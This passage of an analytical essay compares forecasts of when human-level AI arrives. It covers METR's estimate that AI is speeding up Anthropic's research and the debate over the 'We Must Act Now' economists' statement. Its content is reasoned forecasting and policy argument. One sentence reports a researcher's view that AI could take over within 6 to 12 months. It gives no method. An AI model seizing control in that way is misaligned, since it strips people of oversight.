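This weakens the argument that AI will take 10 to 20 years because the boom will end. A slowdown lowers the chance that AI arrives in the 2030s, but it moves much of that probability beyond mid-century, so fifty years no longer looks unlikely. Modelers at the AI Futures Project describe the same effect, with slower growth in computing power and research labor spreading the later part of their forecast over more years. A forecaster needs another reason to put most of the probability between five and fifty years, such as Erdil's estimate of how much computing power the work requires, or steady improvement in algorithms.

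The model leaves out improvements to algorithms, including those that AI itself might find. If AI researchers can replace human ones, progress could continue after spending levels off. But a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that the difficulty of dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results could still slow millions of automated researchers.

### How much probability lies in the tails

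Ord gave a 10% chance of arrival within 3 years, 50% within 12 and 90% within 100. To estimate the chances at 5 and 50 years, we need a curve through those points. A lognormal curve is a natural choice because it works in ratios: 6 years and 24 years are equally far from 12, since one is half of it and the other double. Ord's early figure is a quarter of his median and his late figure is more than eight times it, so the curve needs a different width, σ, on each side:

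early σ = ln(12/3) / 1.28 = 1.08

late σ = ln(100/12) / 1.28 = 1.65

The 1.28 is the number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve to its 10% and 90% points. If Φ is the share of a normal curve that lies below a given point, then:

chance within 5 years = Φ(ln(5/12) / 1.08) = Φ(−0.81) = 21%

chance beyond 50 years = 1 − Φ(ln(50/12) / 1.65) = 1 − Φ(0.86) = 19%

Ord's forecast makes it unlikely that the wait will be under five years and unlikely that it will be over 50, but the two outcomes have a combined probability of 40%. Another forecaster might have the same median of 12 years but give only a 5% chance to the first five. With equal widths on both sides of the median, σ is 0.53, and the chance beyond 50 years is under 1%. This forecaster therefore puts about 5% of the probability outside the range of five to 50 years, compared with Ord's 40%.

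The same method gives rough figures for other forecasts, which have different targets and starting dates. Erdil published no late figure, so his entry in the last column assumes that both sides of his curve have the same width.

| Forecast | Within 5 years | 5 to 50 years | Beyond 50 years or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, March 2026 | 21% | 60% | 19% |
| Narrow curve, same median | 5% | 95% | under 1% |
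| Erdil, April 2025 | 15% | 61% | 24% |
| Median panel expert, spring 2026 | 3% | 67% | 30% |
| Alexander, 2026 | 40% | 53% | 7% |

The panel figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. In all four real forecasts, most of the probability falls in the middle range, but at least 30% falls outside it, so none resembles the narrow curve.

### An estimate of 0.4%

In 2023 two forecasters went much further than calling an early date unlikely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, entered a contest whose judges gave chances of about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043. They required AI that could do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at no more than human cost, and that people had already deployed at scale. They listed ten conditions, estimated the chance of each on the assumption that the earlier ones held, and multiplied:

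0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.4%

The first five are technical: suitable algorithms, the ability to learn faster than humans, running costs below $25 an hour, cheap robots, and enough chips and electricity. The other five are that regulation, caution prompted by AI itself, war, pandemics and depressions don't derail the work.

The usual objection is that multiplying the probabilities of many steps makes almost anything look improbable. Ten steps with an 80% chance each give 11%, and at 90% each they give 35%, so a modest underestimate at each step greatly lowers the result. Such underestimates are easy to make because meeting one condition makes others more likely. If cheap, fast-learning AI already existed, people would have much better tools for designing robots and far more reason to build power plants. People who estimate the steps one at a time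 tend to picture today's world at each step, and they can overlook routes that avoid a step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that any such framework is "almost fated to produce low odds," but said that they had raised their estimates for chip factories and power plants to allow for a world close to AGI, and that their steps were general enough to cover the alternative routes.

Their reply is reasonable, but the result also depends on some very uncertain inputs. To reach 16% for running costs, they assumed that a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times Erdil's figure. Later evidence suggests that their cost estimate was too pessimistic, at least for software. Wiblin cites an analysis by Redwood Research in which AI completed METR's tasks for about 3% of what people would charge. Raising the cost and learning estimates to 80% each brings the total to 4%,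 ten times their original result but still below every judge's figure. Part of the remaining gap comes from the demanding definition, under which an AI that replaced every office worker but no plumbers would not count.

### Unlikely and safe to ignore

In his Forethought essay, Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The eruption is unlikely, but it would be absurd for the mayor to carry on as if it won't happen. Whether a risk is safe to ignore depends on its probability, the cost of a precaution, and how much harm the precaution would prevent. The word "unlikely" covers chances of 21%, 5%, and 0.4%. At 21%, a precaution pays for itself if it would prevent losses of about five times its cost, but the losses must be 20 times the cost at 5% and 250 times at 0.4%.

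Most of the middle-range forecasts also date from before the fall of 2026. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow progress. They mean AI good enough that an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Even if they are right, AI might still be unable to run a café or wire a house by 2031, so someone forecasting the automation of all work, including physical work, can still defend calling five years unlikely.

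For most work done on a computer, it has become hard to hold that position with much confidence. It was easier to defend when coding agents barely worked and the median forecasts of people like Patel were seven years away. It is still reasonable to put the chance somewhat below one-half by the end of 2031. Putting it at 5% requires confidence either that AI research will stay hard to automate for years, or that automating it will do little to improve AI at work that can't be checked automatically. The second depends on how much training on checkable tasks improves performance on other tasks, and Wiblin found no published evidence that settles this.

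## The view that human-level AI is a year or so away

The AI Futures Project published a second forecast on November 10, alongside its forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The second is more relevant to a finance ministry, although it too is about what AI will be able to do rather than how widely it will be used.

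The group expects such rapid progress because AI now does part of the work of improving AI. If better models make researchers faster, the next models arrive sooner and speed up research further. How soon this leads to runaway progress depends on how much AI already speeds up research, and until this fall outsiders could do little more than guess at that. The group revised its forecast mainly because METR produced an estimate from inside Anthropic.

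### How much faster Anthropic is moving

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff would not be surprised by a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3. They spent eleven weeks on the study, interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewing internal data on test scores, computing power, hiring and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the findings.

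The main public evidence for this view is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines scores on many tests. It rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterward, according to a chart in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR estimates that the later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

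METR then guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The extra speed is 0.9 times the old rate, so AI's part of it is about 0.7:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

This agrees with the 1.7-fold speedup that Lifland and colleagues take from METR's report. They calculate that this speedup puts AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. With METR's looser bounds of 1.3 and 3, the same formula gives 1.24 and 2.6.

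For a 1.7-fold speedup, researchers must work much more than 1.7 times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that a model's ability depends on both its algorithms and the computing power used to train it. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Finding better algorithms takes labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor speeds up, it must speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that labor must speed up roughly tenfold. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speedup at 12-fold.

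### From a speedup to a date

Lifland and colleagues turned these figures into dates in several ways.

| What they extend or simulate | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's "research taste," at the recent rate of progress | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The growing effect of each extra index point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
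| Speedups that staff report for themselves | Mid-2028 |
| Runs of the group's full model that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. The group extends its recent growth in a straight line, so this method gives a date in 2027 even if progress never accelerates again. Only the full model includes the loop in which better AI speeds up the next round of research. (The group also used a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which yields superintelligence in about a year if improvements in software alone can sustain runaway progress.)

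The dates are close together, but most of the methods rely on data from one company, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

The February date also comes from an unusual procedure, in which the group kept only the simulated histories that matched its new estimate of how much AI is speeding up progress. That treats the estimate, 1.7 times, as settled. In August, even the group's most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large in November. If METR's findings were ten times as likely with a real speedup of that size as without one (an invented figure), someone who started at 4% should move to about 29%, and would still think the speedup was probably smaller.

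After a surprise, the group reasonably concluded that its August model was wrong, but it has not yet worked out why. Because the model failed in August, its predictions for February are unreliable. When the group also required the simulated histories to show a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the predicted date moved later.

### Forecasts that moved both ways

Kokotajlo's forecasts had been getting later before they got earlier. When *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, his median for an intelligence explosion, the period of runaway progress, had already slipped from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. By early 2026 he did not expect even fully automated coding until late 2029. The group calls this milestone the automated coder: a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. These are the median dates:

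| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

By November both men thought a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland's forecast had changed by at least two years in under three months.

Some of the change in the forecast came from new data and some from judgment. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) used new measurements of how quickly AI was mastering longer programming tasks, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the task length an automated coder would need to handle from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a steady trend, that decision alone shortens the forecast by 1.6 doublings, or about six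 months.

The group also checks its scenario against events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that the quantities they could measure had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in July as more data came in, and in August the group put it at 70–90%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, the scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%.

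In the scenario, coding is fully automated at the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would take 32 months, until late 2027, and superintelligence would follow in mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, the group estimated mid-2028 for full automation of coding and mid-2030 for superintelligence. One of the measures running behind in February was AI's effect on the speed of AI research, the same measure that put the group ahead of its scenario in November.

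Such changes are a good reason to distrust narrow ranges. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland's 80% interval for the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. A planner who used that whole range in August would already have had to allow for 2027, while one who used only the median of January 2030 would have lost more than two years of preparation time in November.

### What OpenAI's agents can do unaided

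OpenAI's plans point to a similar date. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI's November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports success rates for the company's agents. In October they completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

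The success rate rose from 23% to 46% in seven months, a 2.9-fold increase in the odds of success. If the odds keep rising at that rate, agents will complete about 87% of these tasks by the end of 2027. That would be remarkable, but a company could hardly dismiss its researchers while agents still failed at one in eight tasks that take a few hours. The comparison may understate the agents' progress, because researchers choose which tasks to give them and probably choose harder ones as the agents improve. However, agents do worse than the average in some areas, and people would be hardest to replace there.

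### Whether AI caused the speedup

In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers METR's central finding significant despite its limits, and notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check the 80% figure, which METR itself calls a guess.

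Unpublished evidence is not necessarily weaker than published evidence. In August, Anthropic published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from an indicator in the private version of that document.

The published evidence allows for a much smaller effect. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. The gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration, it contributes a speedup of about 1.3. That would be roughly in line with Greenblatt's expectation of 1.15 to 1.3 for this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

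The most detailed reply to the November update is by Karthik Tadepalli, who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not in computing power for experiments. A company has good reason to let its researchers run more experiments as they become more productive. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that accounting for this extra computing power brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. At 50%, the 1.7-fold speedup becomes 1.45-fold. The part of the acceleration that comes from extra computing power would also fade if the supply of chips cannot keep up.

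Staff reports of a 12-fold speedup are weaker evidence still, since they come from emoji reactions in Slack. Tadepalli tests such claims with a formula of Greenblatt's:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment computing^0.45

If AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its experiment computing than its frontier models, because 7^0.55 × 0.09^0.45 is about 1. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to that trade. OpenAI asked its own researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to use frontier models instead of the older GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 30%. By the same formula, that implies a speedup of only about 1.3. But these researchers work at another company, and because they were comparing frontier models with GPT-5.2, their answers leave out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed.

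Other measurements of the effect vary widely. In a survey by METR (2026), the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing work worth only 1.4 to 2 times as much. METR's controlled experiment with programmers suggested gains of 4% to 20%. METR (2026) considers that result unreliable and probably too low, because many developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. The true speedup is probably between what people report and what the experiment found.

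Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind, whose latest public models have nearly caught up with its rivals' even though its research automation results look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic. If AI's help with research were already decisive, the company getting the most help should be pulling ahead. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Google may still be behind on unreleased models.

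### From AI research to other office work

The forecast about white-collar work depends on a further step, from automating AI research to replacing lawyers, accountants and managers. One reading of "likely" is a 70% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and the middle of the group's range is a 50% chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028. Together, these figures imply that if the AI researcher arrives in 2027, there is about a 71% chance that AI can also do those other jobs by the end of that year.

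METR's findings do little to support this view, because they concern well-specified tasks and METR is unsure how far they carry over to broader work. Tadepalli observes that people who expect a long wait mostly dispute the step from such tasks to broader work. They think AI will need data from each new field, which an AI researcher can't collect simply by thinking faster. If a superhuman AI researcher could learn from far less data, as it might, the objection would no longer apply. But nobody has built one, and someone who thought in October that AI would struggle to run a café has little reason to change their mind because of AECI.

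Most people who reacted to the update still moved their forecasts earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, much sooner than his 2025 forecast suggested. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also thinks many people were reacting to things the companies had been saying for months. If so, some of the November revisions were late corrections rather than responses to new evidence.

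### Slowing down on purpose

All the group's dates describe what would happen if companies went about as fast as they could. To get a forecast of what will happen, we have to add the chance that they don't. Suppose a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 at full speed and a 15% chance under a serious slowdown, and that the chance of such a slowdown is one in three. Then the overall chance is

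2/3 × 60% + 1/3 × 15% = 45%.

These numbers are invented, but they show how a forecaster can believe the group's technical argument and still think 2027 less likely than not.

A slowdown is now plausible. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist hopes for one. In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed laws that would require outside testing, let governments block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Four generations of models would take only 8 to 12 months longer under his proposal, even if all useful work stopped during each wait.

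Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In a December response to Amodei's essay, the AI Futures Project modeled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues in the meantime, and the delay does not stop its competitors.

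An international agreement could have a far larger effect, possibly adding years, but its chances depend on elections, rivalry with China and how frightened people become, none of which can be predicted by extrapolating from test scores. Forecasts can also change the outcome. Lifland and colleagues published theirs partly to persuade people to pause, so it becomes less likely to come true if people find it convincing. If there is a real slowdown and 2028 begins without a superhuman AI researcher, it will be hard to tell whether the group misjudged the technology or governments and companies took the group's advice.

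## The argument for preparing now whatever the date, and its critics

A finance ministry could plan for 2027, 2038 or 2050 and cite a serious forecast for each. Several economists and philosophers argue that it doesn't have to choose. If an early date is possible and preparations are slow, they think the work should start now, even if AI will probably take decades. Their argument has five premises:

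1. AI able to do most work could arrive within a few years, and the chance is too high to ignore.
2. If it arrives while taxes, benefits and schools still depend on most people earning wages, the harm will be large.
3. Preparing those institutions takes years.
4. Clear evidence that the change is coming may appear too late to prepare.
5. Starting early is affordable, even if AI then takes decades.

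Only the chance of an early date concerns AI alone. How long preparation takes and what it costs depend on legislatures, budgets and agencies. The size of the harm and the usefulness of any warning depend on both AI and these institutions, because a fast change does less damage to a country that can respond faster. A hurricane forecast gives a town a few days' warning, so the town can wait for the forecast if it only needs to board up windows, but not if it needs to build a sea wall.

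None of the five premises is about what AI can do today. Someone who thinks current models are overrated can accept them all, as long as they don't claim to know how good the models of 2031 will be. Present abilities matter only as evidence about the chance of an early date, and the conclusion can hold even if that estimate changes a lot. If the chance is halved, a precaution has to prevent only twice the losses to pay for itself.

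The argument also predates today's models. In the Forethought essay, Ord draws on Toner's account of the years before ChatGPT, when people with "short" timelines expected AI in 10 to 20 years. They still wanted to start preparing then, because it could take a long time.

### Three scenarios and a portfolio

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, made the case for preparing now in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (2023), published in the International Monetary Fund's magazine. He asked policymakers to consider three futures. In the first, AI automates some mental work, and the people it displaces move into new jobs that are more productive on average. In the second, AI gradually reaches AGI over 20 years and can then do every human work task. In the third, AI reaches that point in only five years, in December 2028.

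Korinek was "highly uncertain" but gave each scenario a chance of more than 10%, so none could be more than 80% likely, and AGI within 20 years had a chance of more than 20%. These claims are hard to dispute because they are weak. He traced part of the disagreement to the open question of whether the brain limits how complex a task people can master. If there is no limit, people can keep moving to harder work as machines take over easier work, but if there is one, machines may reach it.

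His answer to this uncertainty was a portfolio approach, much as an investor who can't tell which company will prosper buys shares in several. A government would check how its taxes, safety nets and financial rules would perform in each scenario, and reform whatever would fail. It could also start small programs that it could expand later. The comparison with investing is imperfect because a government can't build a benefits agency as quickly as an investor can buy a share, but that delay is a reason for governments to diversify earlier than investors need to.

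Korinek also wanted policymakers to watch for signs of which scenario was unfolding, including AI test scores, investment in AI, adoption by firms and, eventually, productivity and employment. His own work shows why some of these signs would come late. In a model he built with Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first in all three scenarios and collapse only when the economy is close to AGI. A government that watched wages would see them rise for years without learning which scenario it was in. Test scores and investment would change sooner, but a finance minister would find it hard to justify tax reform by citing AI test scores. Korinek presented the model as an illustration, not a prediction, and it leaves out many things that could slow adoption.

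In his testimony for a US Senate forum the same year, *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future*, Korinek recommended that lawmakers work out what each scenario would mean for workers and begin building the administrative capacity to respond. Lawmakers can do both without knowing the date.

Anthropic, an AI company, hired Korinek in March 2026, on leave from the University of Virginia, to study how transformative AI could change the economy. His title is head of Transformative AI Economic Studies, according to *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* (Buie-Moltz, 2026). Anthropic predicts "far more dramatic progress" within two years, and it benefits when investors and customers believe this. Korinek's IMF essay appeared more than two years before he took the job, and anyone can check its premises without trusting him. His more recent statements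 about how little time is left deserve somewhat more caution.

### Two mistakes with an uncertain date

Ord thinks policymakers tend to make two mistakes when experts tell them the date is uncertain. The first is to choose whichever credible date is most convenient. A minister who doesn't want to spend money can settle on 2060, knowing that no expert can prove it wrong. Optimists can make the same mistake with an early date, for instance by leaving the national debt alone because they expect AI to produce enough growth soon to pay for it. On a Cato Institute podcast, John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution called this "a very poor kind of planning," although he opposes early action on jobs.

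The second mistake is to wait until the uncertainty goes away. Ord expects it to last until the events are almost upon us, when only the crudest responses will still be possible. A government that waits could still mail checks within weeks, but it wouldn't have time to redesign the tax system. However, Ord is mainly thinking of AI's abilities. If firms adopt AI slowly, we could have more warning of its economic effects, so his argument is weaker for jobs than for the dangers he has most in mind.

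He recommends giving early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, because that is when the world would be least prepared. But he warns against plans that depend on present details. By 2035 there may be different leading companies, governments and core technologies. A law written around the AI companies of 2026 could be useless by then, while a better way of paying benefits would probably still help.

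The possibility of early disruption supports starting slow projects now less than the argument suggests. If a new system takes five years to build and AI transforms work in two, a system started today will not be ready in time. Starting today rather than in three years helps only if the disruption comes roughly five to eight years from now, or if a half-built system is useful. The case for starting slow projects now therefore depends more on the possibility of disruption in the early 2030s than in 2027.

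### "We Must Act Now"

The argument reached a wide public on July 13, 2026, when a group of economists and AI researchers released "We Must Act Now: A Statement on AI's Transformation of the Economy." The statement has four sentences, as ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) points out. It begins, "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years," and adds that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, over "a vastly shorter time frame." It lists large-scale job displacement among the risks and major gains in living standards among the opportunities. It therefore calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now to understand the economics of transformative AI and to create incentives, safeguards and institutions that will "steer AI in a direction that complements humans" and is good for society.

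Korinek organized the statement with Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto and Tom Cunningham of METR. Their announcement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), reports more than 200 initial signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates. A Reuters report, BNN Bloomberg's *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI’s economic impact* (2026), puts the number of laureates at 15. The initial signatories included OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Within days nearly 2,000 people had signed, including Paul Krugman from the left and Tyler Cowen and Niall Ferguson from the right, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*.

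The statement covers only part of the argument. It cautiously raises the possibility of an early date and of large effects, but leaves out how long preparation takes, how much warning there would be and what early action would cost. Korinek addressed some of these gaps in a comment released alongside it, writing that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late." The statement contains no probabilities or specific policies.

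That caution allowed people with very different expectations to sign. The Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson signed five months after Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) doubted, in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, that AGI was "anywhere close to imminent." They could sign without giving up that doubt, because the argument requires only that an early date be possible. Acemoglu had a further reason to sign, since he had helped revise the text and particularly supported its call to steer AI, which he has been making for over a decade. Steering means changing what companies build. Much of the criticism applies only to steering, and a government can prepare its tax and benefit systems without it.

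### A call to act that names no action

In *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) objects first that the statement doesn't say what anyone should do. If the organizers publish specific proposals later, he argues, few people will remember who signed only the first text, so signing it amounts to endorsing unknown policies.

Smith's criticism of the statement is correct, but the wider argument is less vague. Korinek had already proposed stress tests, tax reform and stronger safety nets in a 2023 essay. Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet* reports that Brynjolfsson has said better data is one of his highest priorities. Smith does identify a gap, though, because nobody can judge whether early action is affordable without knowing what the action is. Gathering better employment data, for example, costs far less than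 replacing the income tax.

A vague call for action can also do harm. *A Call For Action on AI Raises More Questions*, a newsletter essay, predicts that politicians will miss the call to "understand" and hear only that they have to do something. Some already have proposals ready, including a moratorium on data centers and a tax on AI usage. The essay cites the European Union's 2016 data protection regulation, which was meant to protect consumers but also increased market concentration, even though the technology was well understood.

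The political scientist Dave Karpf makes almost the opposite complaint. He thinks the statement is too empty to lead to any policy and amounts to a request for research funding. He thinks it mainly helps the AI industry, which needs a steady supply of stories about an imminent revolution. He places it in a series with the 2023 letter that demanded a six-month pause in AI development and with *AI 2027*. Whether or not he is right about its purpose, repeated urgent warnings have a downside. Ord worries that if a widely quoted year passes uneventfully, the public will dismiss the people who named it, and fewer people may then listen to a later, better-founded warning.

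### Whether anyone can steer AI

Smith's second objection is that steering is close to impossible, because inventors don't know whether their inventions will replace workers or make them more valuable. James Watt could not have predicted most uses of steam power. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, predicted the end of human radiologists within a few years, but their hiring and pay boomed. Smith also expects that the steering would fall to a panel of experts, who would reward and punish lines of research more or less at random.

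Acemoglu and colleagues reply that design matters, illustrating this with three imaginary tools for aircraft maintenance. One guides "any kid with a screwdriver" through a repair, so airlines no longer need to pay for a trained mechanic's skill. Another helps trained mechanics diagnose harder faults. The third teaches them to maintain spacecraft, a new kind of work that few people can do. All three could use similar AI, but they would affect a mechanic's pay very differently.

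Real products are harder to sort. Acemoglu and colleagues compare an AI assistant that coaches custodial workers through their tasks with the app Amazon uses to direct and monitor its delivery drivers. They guess that the two use much the same technology and differ in what the employer wants from it, and they admit they can't forecast which design will win. The economist Joshua Gans finds the definition itself confused because it requires AI to both spread expertise and raise its value, when expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce. Universal schooling, for example, made literacy less of an advantage for the few who already had it, yet people don't call schooling bad for workers.

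Smith is probably right that officials can't pick good inventions one at a time, but governments could try to influence the direction of AI without doing that. INET, an economics institute, points out that labor is often the most heavily taxed part of production. This gives firms a reason to replace workers even when a machine is no better. Lowering taxes on labor would weaken that incentive, and nobody would have to predict what the next model will do, though the effect might be small.

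Steering is also least useful in the future that most worries the signatories. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, in *Steering Technological Progress*, find in a theoretical model that the benefits of steering grow at first as technology makes labor less valuable, then shrink past a certain point, where the best policy shifts toward redistribution. If machines can do nearly everything, little human work is left for them to complement. The case for preparing therefore doesn't depend on steering. Dropping the word "steer" from the statement would remove Acemoglu's favorite idea, but it would also answer much of Smith's criticism. Henderson, in *This is something*, agrees with the statement's first two points and finds "steer" the most troubling word because it sounds like government control.

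### Waiting until the effects appear

Smith's last objection applies to large economic interventions in general, not only to steering. Employment has held up so far, and he thinks today's AI may already complement workers well. If so, the best economic policy could be to do nothing, and a large intervention could leave ordinary workers worse off. He cites the collectivization of agriculture and Mao's backyard production as warnings.

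Healthy employment today is consistent with all five premises, though it makes a very fast disruption somewhat less likely. The examples of disastrous intervention are a stronger objection, because they show that preparation can do far more harm than wasting the money spent on it. But in those examples a state took over a whole sector, so they are strong evidence against nationalizing AI and very little evidence against measuring its effects on jobs. Smith wants action on AI's security risks, so he disputes the evidence about jobs and the proposed remedies, not precaution in general.

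Cochrane makes the fullest case for waiting. Monks, wagon drivers and farmers all found other work when machines took over theirs. If AI does cause problems, he thinks governments can react "in real time," as they did with aircraft safety, where early designers did not need a regulator's guidance and people fixed faults as they found them. Cochrane also warns that rules meant to protect jobs can destroy them, because firms that can't easily fire people hesitate to hire them, which would be especially harmful when many people need new work.

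Learning from accidents worked for aircraft because aviation grew over decades and no single crash threatened the whole economy. Cochrane expects AI to spread slowly too, with productivity rising gradually as people adapt. If he is right, there will be time to respond, and the premise that warning will come too late is wrong. But if AI displaces large numbers of people within two or three years, his advice to react in real time is risky, because it will mean writing new laws during the emergency. We can't tell from the history of slower technologies how fast AI will change the economy.

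He also wants economists to identify a market failure before they propose a remedy. One, from Acemoglu and colleagues, is that managers may prefer tools that weaken their employees' bargaining power, even if other tools would produce more. A simpler one is that hardly anyone can buy private insurance against their whole occupation losing its value. That is an old reason for public unemployment insurance, and it would be stronger if many occupations lost their value at once.

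### McAfee's edit

Andrew McAfee has studied technology and work with Brynjolfsson for 15 years and founded a company with him, but he would not sign either. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, he goes through the letter line by line. He would have used a stronger word than "may" in the first sentence. He doubts that AI will transform the economy in an unprecedented way by 2030, and he dislikes that the letter mentions job losses before gains in living standards.

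He mainly objects to what he calls upstream governance, in which governments build rules and institutions for effects nobody has seen yet. The effects might turn out smaller or better than people fear, or existing institutions might cope with them. The new rules might also be bad ideas, and he wonders how many signers of the 2023 pause letter still think a pause would have been wise.

All three are possible, but none is certain, so they are more a reason to choose preparations carefully than to make none. McAfee seems to accept this, because he rewrote the statement instead of rejecting it. In his version, AI "is likely to become" radically more powerful, although he says he copied that sentence from the original. He writes that AI will bring major gains along with new risks, harms and disruptions, and that its benefits and shocks "might come quickly." He concludes that economists, policymakers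 and technology leaders must act now to understand AI and to build "the capabilities needed to respond quickly and effectively."

McAfee still argues for preparing under uncertainty. He agrees with the signatories that AI could change the economy soon, that research can't wait and that leaders should start building institutions before the effects are clear. But they want institutions that shape AI, while he wants institutions that can react to it. His position is close to what Korinek recommended to the Senate in 2023, when he asked for administrative capacity to respond and for reforms that work in every scenario.

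The weak point in McAfee's plan is its reliance on a quick response. An agency can have excellent data and trained staff and still need a legislature to authorize each payment. One of his readers replied that Congress still hasn't dealt with social media's harm to children after more than a decade. To respond quickly, a government would have to write some rules before the effects appear, setting out what it will do and when. McAfee could accept such rules and still object to steering, because they would govern the state's own response and leave companies free to build what they like.

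### Whether the argument proves too much

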